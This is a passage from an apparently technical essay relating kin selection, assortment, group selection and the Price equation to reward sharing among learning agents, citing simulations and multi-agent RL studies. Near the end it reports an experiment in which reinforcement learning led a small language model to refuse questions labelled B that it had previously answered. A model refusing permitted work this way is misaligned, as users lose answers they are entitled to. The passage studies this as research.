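The first two rows add up to +0.125, so selection would favour helping if they were the only effects. The third row brings the total down to −0.21. Two thirds of the additional offspring stay on the patch, and because it has only four places, they crowd out an equal number of competitors. Two thirds of those competitors were also born on the patch and are the helper's relatives.

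Other numbers don't rescue the helper. For any N and f, the total is

(1 − f²R)(b/N − c).

The first bracket is always positive, so helping spreads only if b/N > c, which means that the helper's own share of the benefit must exceed her cost. Few people would call that altruism. The threshold does not depend on R or f, because when more offspring stay at home, the increase in competition between neighbours exactly offsets the increase in their relatedness. Taylor found the same threshold for sexual reproduction, including the system of ants and bees, in which males have only one set of chromosomes.

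Altruism can evolve if the young help each other just before they disperse, because the help reaches kin while they are still together and many of the survivors then compete elsewhere. Suppose each of the four females has ten young. The threshold is still b > 4c, but forty young now share the benefit, so a helper has to get back only a tenth of its cost, and Taylor accepts this as altruism.

Hamilton anticipated this difficulty in 1971, when he called a strict version of such a population "rather hostile to altruism" (quoted in another 1992 article by Taylor). But according to *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994), Hamilton's rule still gives the right answer if one measures relatedness against the local competitive neighbourhood, much as for the two honeybee queens fighting over one colony. A training algorithm that scores agents against their own groupmates could cause a similar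 cancellation.

### Helping on a network

Limited movement can favour helping when competition works differently. In 2006, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, placed individuals on a fixed network where each has k neighbours. A helper pays c for every neighbour, and each neighbour gets b. They found that selection favours helping when

b/c > k.

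Here, selection "favours" helping if the descendants of a single helper take over the whole population more often than they would by chance. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping can spread on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a grid where everyone has four. It never spreads in a population where everyone is linked to everyone else.

This result requires death–birth updating, in which a random individual dies at each step and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances in proportion to their fitness. Offspring settle next to their parents, so helpers form clusters. When a helper and a non-helper compete for the same place, the helper therefore has on average one more helper among its other neighbours than the non-helper has. It receives b more from them but loses c by helping each of its k neighbours. Its net advantage is b − ck, which is positive when b/c > k.

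The rule changes if places change hands in another way:

| Updating rule | What happens at each step | Helping spreads when | Required b/c on a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | A random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the place | b/c > k | More than 2 |
| Imitation | A random individual keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with higher scores more likely to win | b/c > k + 2 | More than 4 |
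| Birth–death | A high scorer is likelier to reproduce, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | Never | None is enough |

Under birth–death updating, the outcome depends on the contest between a helper and a non-helper who are neighbours. The helper again has one more helper among its other neighbours than the non-helper does, but the non-helper also has the helper itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same amount of help, and only the helper loses payoff by helping. Under death–birth updating, the competitors are neighbours of the empty place and often not of each other, so less of a helper's help goes to its current competitor. Helping can therefore spread under death–birth updating but decline under birth–death updating, even when the network and payoffs are identical.

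The formula is an approximation for weak selection and for populations much larger than k. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked it in simulations with 100 and 500 individuals and up to ten neighbours each, running every case a million times. Helping never did better than chance when b/c was below the threshold, but sometimes b/c had to be somewhat above the threshold before helping did better than chance. The formula fit better in the larger population, and a little worse on networks where a few individuals have very many links.

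They compare 1/k, where k is the number of neighbours, to relatedness, because an individual with fewer neighbours has more of its fate tied to each of them. In *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network*, Grafen took that comparison further by analysing the ring with Hamilton's methods, which he complained biologists still underrated. The network and inclusive fitness approaches don't conflict, because offspring that settle near their parents make neighbours into kin. The updating rule determines how much of that advantage competition removes.

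### Artificial parents

Both theories leave out most of what an animal or an agent has to do, such as finding food and noticing who is nearby. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) simulates up to 2,500 agents on a grid of 100 by 100 squares where plants grow. A small neural network controls each agent. It doesn't learn during the agent's life, and an offspring gets a copy of its parent's network with small random changes.

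These agents lose energy as they live and move, gain it by eating, and die when it runs out. Nobody scores them. An agent with enough energy can produce an offspring on a nearby square. It can also give some of its own energy to an agent directly in front of it. Agents can see which nearby agents are infants and which are their own offspring. Since an offspring is nearly a copy of its parent, r is close to 1, and feeding offspring should spread when the food is worth more to the infant than to the parent.

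Taylor-Davies and colleagues made life harder for infants by reducing the energy they got from plants, making them fail more often when eating, or slowing their movement. The harsher the conditions, the more a meal prolonged an infant's life. Agents in these worlds also fed others more, and favoured their own offspring more strongly than one would expect from how often they happened to face them. But the runs varied a lot, and the estimated benefit of a meal explained only about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding (on a logarithmic scale).

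Further runs removed one source of assortment at a time. In one set, agents could still recognise infants but not their own offspring. In another, offspring appeared at random places on the grid. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit of feeding and how much agents fed their young, and random birthplaces weakened it considerably more. So recognition and limited movement both contributed, although the experiment doesn't show that either was necessary. Their effects are also hard to separate, because being able to recognise its offspring is of little use to a parent when the offspring is on the other side of the grid.

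The simulation is good evidence that assortment can produce costly help without a designer rewarding it. But it tests an easy case, because models of selection could explain parental care even before Hamilton. Taylor's cancellation may also have been weaker here, because parents could pick out their own young instead of feeding the whole neighbourhood.

### Acting as one would want everyone to act

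So far, assortment has determined only which behaviour spreads. Alger and Weibull ask which preferences evolution would favour in individuals who choose their own actions. In their model, individuals meet in pairs, cannot see each other's preferences, and choose the action they like best. Preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common.

One might expect evolution to produce altruists. An altruist who chooses x when the other player chooses y maximises

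π(x, y) + α·π(y, x),

where π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y, and α is how much the altruist cares about the other's payoff. This is reward sharing with w = α. But the preference that Alger and Weibull found to be stable is

(1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x).

The second term is the payoff the individual itself would get if the other player also chose x, so it includes no one else's payoff. At κ = 0 the individual is selfish. At κ = 1 it always does what would be best if everyone did it, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could want to be universal. In their model, evolution leads to a κ equal to the degree of assortment, r.

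To see why, suppose that almost everyone plays x and a rare newcomer plays y. The newcomer meets another y-player with probability r and an x-player otherwise, so its average payoff is (1 − r)·π(y, x) + r·π(y, y). This is what the stable preference with κ = r assigns to the choice y. Individuals with this preference therefore already make the choice that would be best for a newcomer, and no newcomer can do better by choosing something else.

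In the donation game the two kinds of preference can't be told apart, because an altruist helps when αb > c and a moral individual when κb > c. They come apart in a game where the players have to coordinate:

| | The other player chooses A | The other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 2 each | 0 each |
| Player chooses B | 0 each | 1 each |

Suppose both players are pure altruists, with α = 1, and both are choosing B. Each values the outcome at 1 + 1 = 2. If either switched to A alone, both would get nothing, so neither switches. Caring even more about the other player wouldn't change this, since the switch would hurt the other player too. A moral individual with κ = 1 chooses A, because each player would get 2 if everyone chose A and only 1 if everyone chose B. In general, a moral individual facing a B-player values A at 2κ and B at 1, so it switches to A when κ > 1/2.

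Team reward doesn't help in this game either. Two learning agents that start by choosing at random will tend towards A, because A has the higher average reward as long as the other agent chooses it more than a third of the time. If they have already settled on B, their training keeps them there. The same is true of agents trained only on their own reward, since both agents always get the same reward. Assortment, by contrast, can move a population from B to A. A few A-players in a population of B-players average 2r, while the B-players average 1, so A spreads if r > 1/2.

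A moral preference can leave the other player worse off than altruism would. A moral individual with κ = 1 still chooses A when meeting a player committed to B, and both get nothing, whereas an altruist would choose B and each would earn 1. Alger and Weibull describe another game in which people would rather meet a selfish stranger than a perfectly moral one, because the players earn something only if they choose different actions.

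The result depends on whether individuals can see which group others belong to. In the business student example, r is about 0.2 when nobody can tell who attended which class, so the stable preference does not lead to helping in a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. If people can see which class someone attended, a separate κ evolves for each kind of encounter. Between classmates it is 39/99, or about 0.39, which is enough for helping. Between members of different classes it is zero, because a new disposition starts in a single class and its carriers never meet it in other classes. Alger and Weibull thus predict that people will favour their own group and be selfish towards outsiders, without wishing to harm them.

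How far this generalises is in dispute. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, a direct reply, gives a counterexample to the main theorem and a way to repair it. It also shows that the result fails if players can settle on equilibria where they randomise or act differently from each other. When randomising is possible, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. The coordination game still shows that the two preferences differ, but which one assortment favours seems to depend on which equilibria are allowed.

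### Counting the same help twice

When agents share rewards and also tend to meet their own kind, adding the two effects together is a mistake. Biologists have made a similar mistake with inclusive fitness by counting all the offspring of an individual's relatives instead of only those that its own behaviour produced. Levin, Caro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness* that Grafen warned against this in 1982 and that Hamilton had already addressed it in 1964.

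Levin and colleagues use the example of nestlings that beg for food. A chick that begs less leaves each parent with more resources for later broods, a benefit of B per parent. If the parents stay together, the later chicks are full siblings, and the gain is 2B × 1/2 = B. If the parents separate, the later chicks are half-siblings, and the gain is 2B × 1/4 = B/2. The chick's restraint adds 2B in total in both cases. Other biologists had argued that separation makes no difference, because two separated parents raise two broods of half-siblings instead of one brood of full siblings, but the chick's restraint doesn't produce the second brood. A comparison of 60 bird species is consistent with Levin and colleagues' argument, since chicks begged less honestly where parents were more likely to separate or die.

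In the donation game, one can count either the help that helpers receive or the help that they give. With r = 0.2 and b = 3, helpers receive 0.6 more than non-helpers. The help they give, weighted by relatedness, is also 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Skyrms explains that the two counts have to agree because what one average helper gives is what another receives. Either count is below the cost of 1, so helping doesn't spread. Adding them gives 1.2, which would wrongly suggest that it does.

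Adding a share of the partner's payoff to one's own can go wrong in the same way. Hamilton used that shortcut in 1971, in an example where it happened to give the right answer. In Skyrms's version, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 while the cooperator gets 1. If the players are clones that always meet their own type, cooperators get 3 and defectors get 2, so cooperation wins. But adding the partner's whole payoff gives each player 6 when both cooperate, 4 when both defect, and 8 when they differ. This makes it seem best to do the opposite of one's partner, which clones can't do.

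Suppose agents train with a reward weight of w = 0.2 and meet their own type with assortment r = 0.2. If an agent's choices don't affect whom it meets, its training favours helping only when wb > c, but wb is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is less than c. If a developer then copies the agents in proportion to their own scores, helping spreads only when rb > c, and rb is also 0.6. Neither step favours helping, even though adding w and r would give 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is more than c.

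The two do combine if the developer makes copies according to the shared reward, meaning an agent's own score plus w times its partner's. A helper's own score is still higher than a non-helper's by rb − c, which may be negative. Its partner's score is higher by b − rc, because the partner receives help but is also likelier to be a helper and pay the cost. Helpers therefore spread when (rb − c) + w(b − rc) is positive, or

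b(r + w)/(1 + rw) > c.

When r and w are both 0.2, the left-hand side is about 1.15. Helpers now spread, even though their own scores are on average 0.4 lower than those of non-helpers. This calculation does not double-count, because the partner's score does help determine how many copies an agent gets.

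## The group selection view and team reward

A developer who copies agents according to their own score plus part of a partner's is already selecting partly on how well each pair does. The developer could go further and copy whole groups in proportion to their total scores, ignoring individual scores. A helper would then lose nothing by scoring less than its groupmates, and helping would spread whenever it raised the group's total. According to the group selection view, competition between groups has had much the same effect in nature and is largely why cooperation exists.

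*Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, a 2016 review, describes two opposing processes. Within a group, selfish individuals do better than helpers. But groups with many helpers may produce more offspring than other groups, or defeat them in direct confrontations. Helping spreads if the second process outweighs the first.

Selection that acts only within groups can reward aggression. When William Muir bred hens by selecting the best individual layers, he produced a hyper-aggressive strain, with many fatal attacks after six generations. A hen can lay more eggs than its cage-mates by bullying them, but this doesn't help it if the breeder selects whole cages by their total number of eggs. The cells of a body are perhaps the best natural example of selection between groups. They reproduce together or not at all, and most leave no descendants of their own. Schossau, Shirmohammadi and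 Hintze (2025), in *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group’s performance by its weakest member*, list multicellular life and insect colonies among the major steps in evolution that biologists have attributed to selection between groups.

According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, selecting groups works because it gives their members a "shared fate". Team reward gives trained agents a shared fate too, because an agent's training reward goes up only if the team's does. At w = 1, the condition for helping, wb > c, becomes b > c, the same as when a developer copies whole groups. Unlike group selection, team reward works with a single team, because training compares the results of that team's different actions.

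### Losing in every group and gaining overall

Helpers can become a smaller share of every group and still become more common overall. For example, one group of 100 might have 90 helpers and another group of 100 might have 10. Without any help, each member would have one offspring. Each helper gives up its one offspring and adds three to the group, shared equally among all 100 members, including the helper.

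| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers before | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per helper | 2.7 | 0.3 | |
| Offspring per non-helper | 3.7 | 1.3 | |
| Helpers after | 243 of 280 (86.8%) | 3 of 120 (2.5%) | 246 of 400 (61.5%) |

The share of helpers falls within each group but rises in the whole population because the group with more helpers has more than twice as many offspring as the other.

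The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, splits this change in two. For groups of equal size it reads

W·Δp = Cov(W_g, p_g) + E(W_g·Δp_g),

where p is the share of helpers in the population, Δp is its change over one generation, and W is the average number of offspring. The subscript g marks the same quantities for a single group. The covariance is positive if groups with more helpers have more offspring. The last term averages the changes inside the groups, giving more weight to groups with more offspring.

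Here W is 2. The two groups average 2.8 and 1.2 offspring, or 0.8 above and below the overall average, and their shares of helpers are 0.4 above and below one half. The covariance is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the last term is −0.09. Dividing both by W gives a gain of 16 percentage points from differences between the groups and a loss of 4.5 points within them, for the net gain of 11.5 points in the table.

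For the gain to last, something has to keep producing groups that differ in their share of helpers. If the groups stay separate under the same rules, the helpers' overall share peaks at about 73% in the third generation and is below 4% by the tenth, because non-helpers take over the group that once had 90% helpers. If everyone is mixed at random instead, groups of 100 from a large population all have nearly the same share of helpers, so the benefit would have to exceed 100 times the cost for helping to spread.

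In 2006 Traulsen and Nowak published a model in which splitting does this. Individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and their offspring join the same group. A group that reaches its maximum size sometimes splits in two, and another group dies out to make room. If splits are rare and payoffs affect reproduction only weakly, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > 1 + n/m,

where n is the maximum group size and m the number of groups. With b = 3 and c = 1, groups of up to 10 members need more than five groups, and groups of up to 100 need more than 50.

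The condition is easier to understand as (b − c)m > cn. Because splits are rare, one type usually takes over a group before it divides. A single helper's descendants must first take over their own group despite a disadvantage of c, which is harder when the group size n is larger. Their group then has an advantage of b − c over groups of non-helpers, which matters more when the number of groups m is larger, because there are more groups to replace. With very many small groups, the threshold approaches b > c. A designer can get the same threshold with one team by changing the reward formula.

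*The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that existing models of this kind, including Traulsen and Nowak's, assume that every group competes equally with every other. Real groups probably compete most with their neighbours. If those neighbours recently split off from the same group, helping groups will often displace other helping groups, much as a helper's extra offspring crowd out her relatives in Taylor's model.

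### What biologists disagree about

In the early 1960s V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals behave in ways that benefit their group, for example by holding back from breeding. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* notes that this argument neglected selection within groups, which works against traits that are costly to individuals. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) describes how other biologists responded. George Williams objected that biologists should not invoke selection between groups when selection between individuals explains the same behaviour more simply. John Maynard Smith modelled mice that breed for a while in separate haystacks and then mix. His work convinced many biologists that group selection needs special conditions, such as small groups, little migration and high relatedness within groups.

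This was a disagreement about facts. Algebra can show which conditions group selection needs, but only observation can show how often animals meet them.

A different argument holds that group selection and inclusive fitness are the same theory in different notation. The example with two groups shows why. A group's average number of offspring is 1 + (b − c)p_g, so the between-group term in the Price equation is (b − c) times the variance of the helpers' share between groups, here 0.16. The within-group term is −c times the average variance inside groups, here 0.09. Helping therefore spreads when

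(b − c) × 0.16 > c × 0.09.

Collecting the terms with c gives b × 0.16/0.25 > c, or 0.64b > c. This is Hamilton's rule, rb > c, because 0.64 is the relatedness r between a helper and those who share its help. On average, 82% of the members of a helper's group are helpers, compared with 50% of the population, so r = (0.82 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.64. The group and relatedness versions are two ways of writing the same condition, so no observation of who helps whom could favour one over the other.

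The two forms may still suggest different causes, which can be misleading. Suppose the trait in the example is fast running, which gives its bearer one more offspring and affects nobody else. The share of fast runners rises by 16.7 percentage points, and the between-group term of the Price equation accounts for 10.7 of them, even though belonging to a group has no effect on anyone's success. Martins and Nomura make the general point that this term can include the effects of selection on individuals. Contextual analysis, a statistical method that separately estimates the effects of an individual's own trait and of its group, would correctly show no group effect here. Whether groups affect their members' success is therefore a question of fact, but one that can't be answered with the Price equation alone.

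The dispute resumed in 2010, when Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued in *Nature* against the usefulness of inclusive fitness. Wilson, an expert on ants, had been one of the theory's main proponents (Woodford 2019, *Evaluating inclusive fitness*). Patrick Abbot and more than a hundred other biologists replied in 2011 that the article misunderstood the theory and misrepresented the evidence for it. In *Nowak et al. reply*, the three maintained that inclusive fitness "is not a constructive theory" and that the actual analysis has to be done with population genetics and game theory. Much of the exchange was about which mathematics to use.

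But the 2010 article also included a model of how insect colonies with sterile workers evolve, which led to a dispute about facts. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, extended the model and rejected its three new conclusions. The original model assumed high relatedness throughout, and when they let relatedness vary, it strongly affected whether sterile workers evolved. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, objected that the added situations had no bearing on real colonies. They also said that the 2010 article had never called relatedness unimportant and had claimed only that other factors decide the outcome when relatedness is high and constant. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, answered that this narrower claim is obvious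 from Hamilton's rule. By then the two sides were fairly close on the biology but still disagreed about the value of the theory.

Few theorists now take either extreme position. Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies, 68 of which discuss whether the two accounts are equivalent. Twelve say they are, without qualification, and three say they are not. Most of the other 53 say that equivalence depends on the model, or that equivalent formulas can still explain different things. One of the two reviewers classified all the studies alone, so the exact counts are uncertain. The argument over inclusive fitness also continues. Wild and West reject a proposed replacement, "folk inclusive fitness", arguing that it predicts correctly only where two errors cancel out.

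### Evolving the motives of learning agents

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tried individual selection, assortment and a form of group selection on agents that also learn. They drew five agents at a time from a population of 50 to play Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, or a version of the orchard game called Harvest, and ran 500 games in parallel. Players could also fine each other. The target of a fine lost 50 points, and the player who imposed it lost 1.

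Reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's policy from game to game. On a slower timescale, an evolutionary algorithm copied successful agents with small random changes. It measured success as apples collected minus fines. Most of the agents also had a "reward network", a very small neural network that computed an additional training reward from the recent earnings of all five players. Depending on the network's settings, another player's earnings could raise or lower an agent's training reward. A reward network works rather like a set of reward weights, except that evolution set the values.

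Without reward networks, groups scored a total of about 0 in Clean Up and about 400 in Harvest, which is what a group gets if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Wang and colleagues then gave each agent its own reward network, which evolved along with the agent. When they matched players at random, the networks made no difference in Clean Up and only a moderate one in Harvest. The networks tended to evolve to be selfish, as one would expect when helpers are no more likely than anyone else to meet helpers.

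For assortative matching, Wang and colleagues ranked the agents by how cooperative they had recently been and put agents of similar rank in the same game. They measured cooperation in Clean Up by the time an agent spent cleaning, and in Harvest by how far an agent's earnings fell below its group's average.

In the final arrangement, reward networks evolved in their own population. All five players in a game used the same network. Evolution copied networks according to the group's total score, but still copied policies according to each player's own score.

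| Matching | Reward network | Network selected on | Result in Clean Up | Result in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | – | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | One per agent | Own score | No better | Moderately better |
| Assortative | None | – | No better | No better |
| Assortative | One per agent | Own score | Very high | Very high |
| Random | One shared by all players | Group's score | Very high | Very high |

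Assortative matching did not help on its own, probably because learning removed the cleaning before selection could favour it. An agent that cleans gets better partners in its next game, but its training counts only rewards from the current one. Bergstrom's calculation concerned hardwired cooperators, which don't learn, so this result may not count against the assortment view. With reward networks, selection can favour networks that make cleaning rewarding, and learning then favours cleaning too.

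The shared network did about as well as assortative matching and a hand-designed dislike of inequality from earlier work, without any measure of who was cooperative. Different networks evolved for the two games. Making other players' earnings rewarding was enough in Clean Up, but Harvest seemed to need something more complicated, perhaps to keep players from taking too many apples. Networks that used players' expected future earnings instead of their past ones were less stable and generally did worse.

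Wang and colleagues took inspiration from group selection but say their setup is not a standard case of it, because policies constantly move from one reward network to another. They compare the network to a cultural norm that can spread independently of the people who follow it. All five players in a game have the same network, so the within-group term of the Price equation is zero. One can equally say that each network interacts only with copies of itself, with a relatedness of 1. The result therefore doesn't show that group selection works better than assortment. The experiment also combined sharing the network with scoring the group, so it can't show what either would do alone. Finally, the agents had perfect information about each other's earnings, which real agents rarely have.

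### Free riding and noisy credit

Team reward stops free riders, agents that benefit from others' help without helping, from outscoring the helpers. But an idle agent still gets as much reward as its hard-working teammates, and training gives it only a weak signal that idling was a mistake.

The donation game shows how weak the signal can be. Suppose each of n agents helps another member of the team half the time, with b = 3 and c = 1. One agent's help adds 2 to the team's total, while the other agents' choices make the total vary with a standard deviation of about √(n − 1). This standard deviation is 2 with five agents, equal to the effect of the agent's own help, and 10 with 101 agents, five times that effect. An agent in the larger team therefore needs about 25 times as many rounds to detect the effect equally well, although the action it should learn is the same.

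Schossau and colleagues address free riding by giving every group member a reward equal to the weakest member's result. Suppose four agents collect 10, 8, 6 and 2 pieces of food. The average is 6.5, but each agent's reward is 2. If the strongest agent collects another piece, the average rises by 0.25 and the reward stays the same. Giving a piece to the weakest agent instead raises everyone's reward to 3 without changing the average. One idle agent can reduce everyone's reward to zero.

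The experiments compared three ways to reward a team: by its weakest member, by the average of its members, and by its best member. In one set, agents with small evolving networks gathered food in a room for 100 steps and could hand it to each other. Some teams consisted of four copies of one agent, others of four agents drawn at random. Evolution ran for 50,000 generations and was repeated 40 times. By the end, the teams of copies collected about as much food under the weakest-member reward as under the average, and shared it much more equally. Rewarding the best member led to one agent holding most of the food. The weakest-member reward also gave the most equal results in experiments with Q-learning and in a second task, where agents crossed an intersection.

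The scheme therefore makes teams more equal without clearly making them more productive. Schossau and colleagues also say it beats selfish strategies, but their experiments include no selfish team for comparison, because all three foraging schemes give every member the same reward. The scheme might do badly where a team needs specialists. In Clean Up, for example, a full-time cleaner picks no apples, so the weakest member's result would be zero however well the team did.

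### Smaller teams and mixed rewards

Sharing reward with fewer agents is another way to make the signal clearer. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding teammates first helps learning and then harms it. Its simplest example has two rooms. Visiting the first makes a reward available in the second. A lone agent gets nothing for visiting the first room, so it has trouble learning to go there. In a team, the visitor gets a share if a teammate is collecting the reward at that moment. As the team grows, though, the average reward settles near the same value whatever any one agent does. Radke and colleagues prove that the information this average carries about the team's actions shrinks to zero.

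In a slightly larger version with four rooms, one agent earned 25% of the best possible reward and a team of two earned 67%. Bigger teams spent too much time in the first room. In Clean Up, teams of two or four did best. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch of river. These experiments don't separate team size from crowding, because adding a teammate also added an agent to the map.

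Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, avoid this problem by always using six agents in Clean Up and changing only how they divide them. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than a single team of six. In the single team, four agents usually cleaned and only two picked apples, while with smaller teams the six agents settled on two cleaners and four pickers. With three teams of two, one team did no cleaning and relied on the other two to do it. Under team reward, free riding had shifted from individuals to teams, but the six agents together still earned more than they did as a single team.

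A designer can also mix rewards. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022), Radke, Larson and Brecht trained six agents, in three teams of two, on a weighted sum of their own reward, their team's average and everyone's average. Converted to reward weights, four of the mixtures compare as follows:

| Training reward | Weight on teammate | Weight on other teams | Average reward | Usual division of labour |
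|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's average | 1 | 1 | 230 | Four clean, two pick |
| 20% own, 80% everyone's | 0.4 | 0.4 | 306 | Two clean, four pick |
| 20% own, 80% team's | 0.67 | 0 | 299 | Two clean, four pick |
| 40% own, 60% team's | 0.43 | 0 | 250 | Fewer than two full-time cleaners |

A little self-interest raised the average by a third compared with full sharing. Under full sharing, cleaners received so much from the two pickers that they never learned to pick apples, even though the group would have earned more if two of them had. The best mixture with everyone's reward has a weight of 0.4, within the range Willis and colleagues estimated for Clean Up using different agents and a different method. In the last row of the table, free riding returned because some agents tried to pick apples while others cleaned. A good mixture is hard to know in advance, and *Learning to Learn Group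 Alignment* (2023) explores agents that adjust their own mixture.

In another of the 2022 experiments with teams, thirty agents in five teams of six played the donation game with partners from any team and could see each partner's team. An agent that helps an outsider loses c and its team gains nothing, so team reward should train agents to refuse. With c = 1 and b = 2, they helped teammates and refused outsiders, but with b = 5 they learned to help outsiders as well.

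Part of the explanation may be that the agents didn't fully distinguish teammates from outsiders. A fifth of an agent's partners were teammates, so at b = 5 an agent that treated everyone alike would add an average of 1/5 × 5 = 1 to its team's total per act of help, which equals the cost. At b = 2 it would add only 0.4. Radke and colleagues suggest that shared rewards vary less and that teammates provide strong feedback in favour of cooperating. Based on the reward weights alone, we would have expected no help for outsiders at either value of b.

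## The objection that training is not natural selection

Inclusive fitness, assortment and group selection all explain why some variants leave more copies than others. In Radke and colleagues' donation game, each of the thirty agents had its own policy, which training repeatedly adjusted, and none of the agents left copies. A sceptic can therefore say that a rule about the spread of genes doesn't apply to such agents, even if the algebra looks similar.

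### Reward and fitness

A designer writes the reward formula and can make helping the better choice by raising the reward weight w. An animal's fitness is a count of its offspring, not a formula that someone wrote. If animals help random strangers, a gene for helping will decline whatever the animals want.

Unlike most rewards, fitness is also relative. A gene becomes more common only if its carriers out-reproduce their competitors, so an animal can gain by hindering a rival's reproduction. An agent trained on its own reward loses nothing when another agent scores higher, unless the designer subtracts the other's reward from its own, as OpenAI did with the enemy team in Dota 2.

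Training also differs from natural selection in its mechanism. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and selection then changes how common they are. A gradient update is based on an estimate of how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect reward, and it shifts them all in the direction that should increase reward. This doesn't require rival versions of the agent, which makes relatedness hard to define, because measuring it involves comparing a recipient with the average of a population in which variants spread.

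The sceptic's last point is that a policy need not contain any representation of reward, even though training uses reward to update it. A developer can switch the reward off after training, and the agent will go on acting as it did. An agent trained at w = 1/2 may simply have learned to help whoever is nearby, in which case it would still help a partner who no longer benefited.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first taught a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The model answered as each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers, and the model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A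 questions rose from 40% to 63%. On B questions it fell from 40% to zero, although these were the same questions with a different label. The training never rewarded refusing, but it rewarded Alice's correct answers to A questions, and the model learned to refuse B questions as Alice does.

The researchers deliberately built both characters into the model, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary training. It does show that gradient updates can sort variants, because here they mostly selected between two policies the model already contained.

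Reinforced habits don't really distinguish training from evolution. A trained agent may help others out of habit without valuing their rewards, but an animal that helps its relatives need not value their offspring either. Habits are a problem mainly for the inclusive fitness view, which expects an agent to treat others in proportion to the weight their rewards had in its training. That expectation may fail in situations the agent never met in training.

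### A population of actions

In a formal reply to the sceptic, Börgers and Sarin's *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (1997) showed that a simple learning rule follows the replicator equation as its steps become very small. In this equation, which is the central one in evolutionary game theory, each variant's share of a population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average payoff.

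Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sets out the learning rule, which requires rewards between 0 and 1. When an agent gets a reward u for an action, it raises that action's probability by αu times the difference between 1 and its current value, where α is the step size. It lowers the probability of each other action by αu times its current value.

Scores in the donation game run from −1 to 3, so adding 1 and dividing by 4 converts them to values of u between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent helps half the time, with α = 0.1. If it helps and receives help (a score of 2, so u = 0.75), its probability of helping rises from 0.5 to 0.5375. If it refuses and receives help (a score of 3, so u = 1), that probability falls to 0.45.

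Let p be the probability of helping, and U_H and U_N the average rewards for helping and not helping. The agent helps with probability p, which adds αU_H(1 − p) on average, and refuses with probability 1 − p, which subtracts αU_N·p. The average change is therefore

α·p(1 − p)(U_H − U_N).

If p is instead the share of helpers in a population, the replicator equation gives the same expression without α, which affects only the speed of change. In the donation game, U_H − U_N is −1/4 whatever the other agent does, so helping dies out. With reward sharing, U_H − U_N is proportional to wb − c, so helping increases when wb > c.

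This result holds for learning, but it describes a different population from Hamilton's. *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* (Nicole, Sollich and Galla, 2016) quotes Börgers and Sarin on the "population of ideas" in a decision maker's mind. In agent 1's mind, helping and refusing compete for a share of agent 1's choices. Agent 2's mind is a separate population, so an idea that spreads in one mind displaces nothing in the other.

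One can work out the relatedness between two such learners. If agent 2 helps with probability q, agent 1 meets help with probability q when it helps, and with the same probability when it refuses. In Bergstrom's calculation, r is the difference between those two chances, which is zero. So the theorem supports wb > c for a single learner, but gives no support to rb > c between learners. (Agents that run copies of one policy are a different matter, because an update to one changes them all.)

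The match with the replicator equation is also only approximate. With steps of ordinary size, chance can push a probability to 0 or 1, and *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that this kind of learner never changes after that. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare a biological model, an imitation model and a learning model that all have the replicator equation as their limit. With finite steps, the three can behave very differently, even in symmetric games with two actions.

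Neural networks add another difference because they typically give each action a score and then convert the scores into probabilities. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects the replicator equation to the natural gradient, a version of gradient learning that corrects for this conversion. Without the correction, an ordinary gradient step on the scores of two actions changes p by 2p(1 − p) times as much as the replicator equation would. That is half as much when p is 50%, and about a fiftieth as much when p is 1%. Helping that has almost disappeared is therefore very slow to return. This may partly explain why Willis and colleagues' agents needed more sharing once they had settled into grabbing everything.

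Barzdukas and colleagues prove a related result for a mixture of fixed policies. If two policies earn the same top reward, ordinary gradient training increases the lead of whichever was more common at the start. Under the replicator equation, their ratio would stay the same. Suppose one policy is kind to outsiders, another is hostile to them, and both do equally well in training. How the trained agent treats outsiders could then depend on which policy it started closer to, and neither w nor r would predict it.

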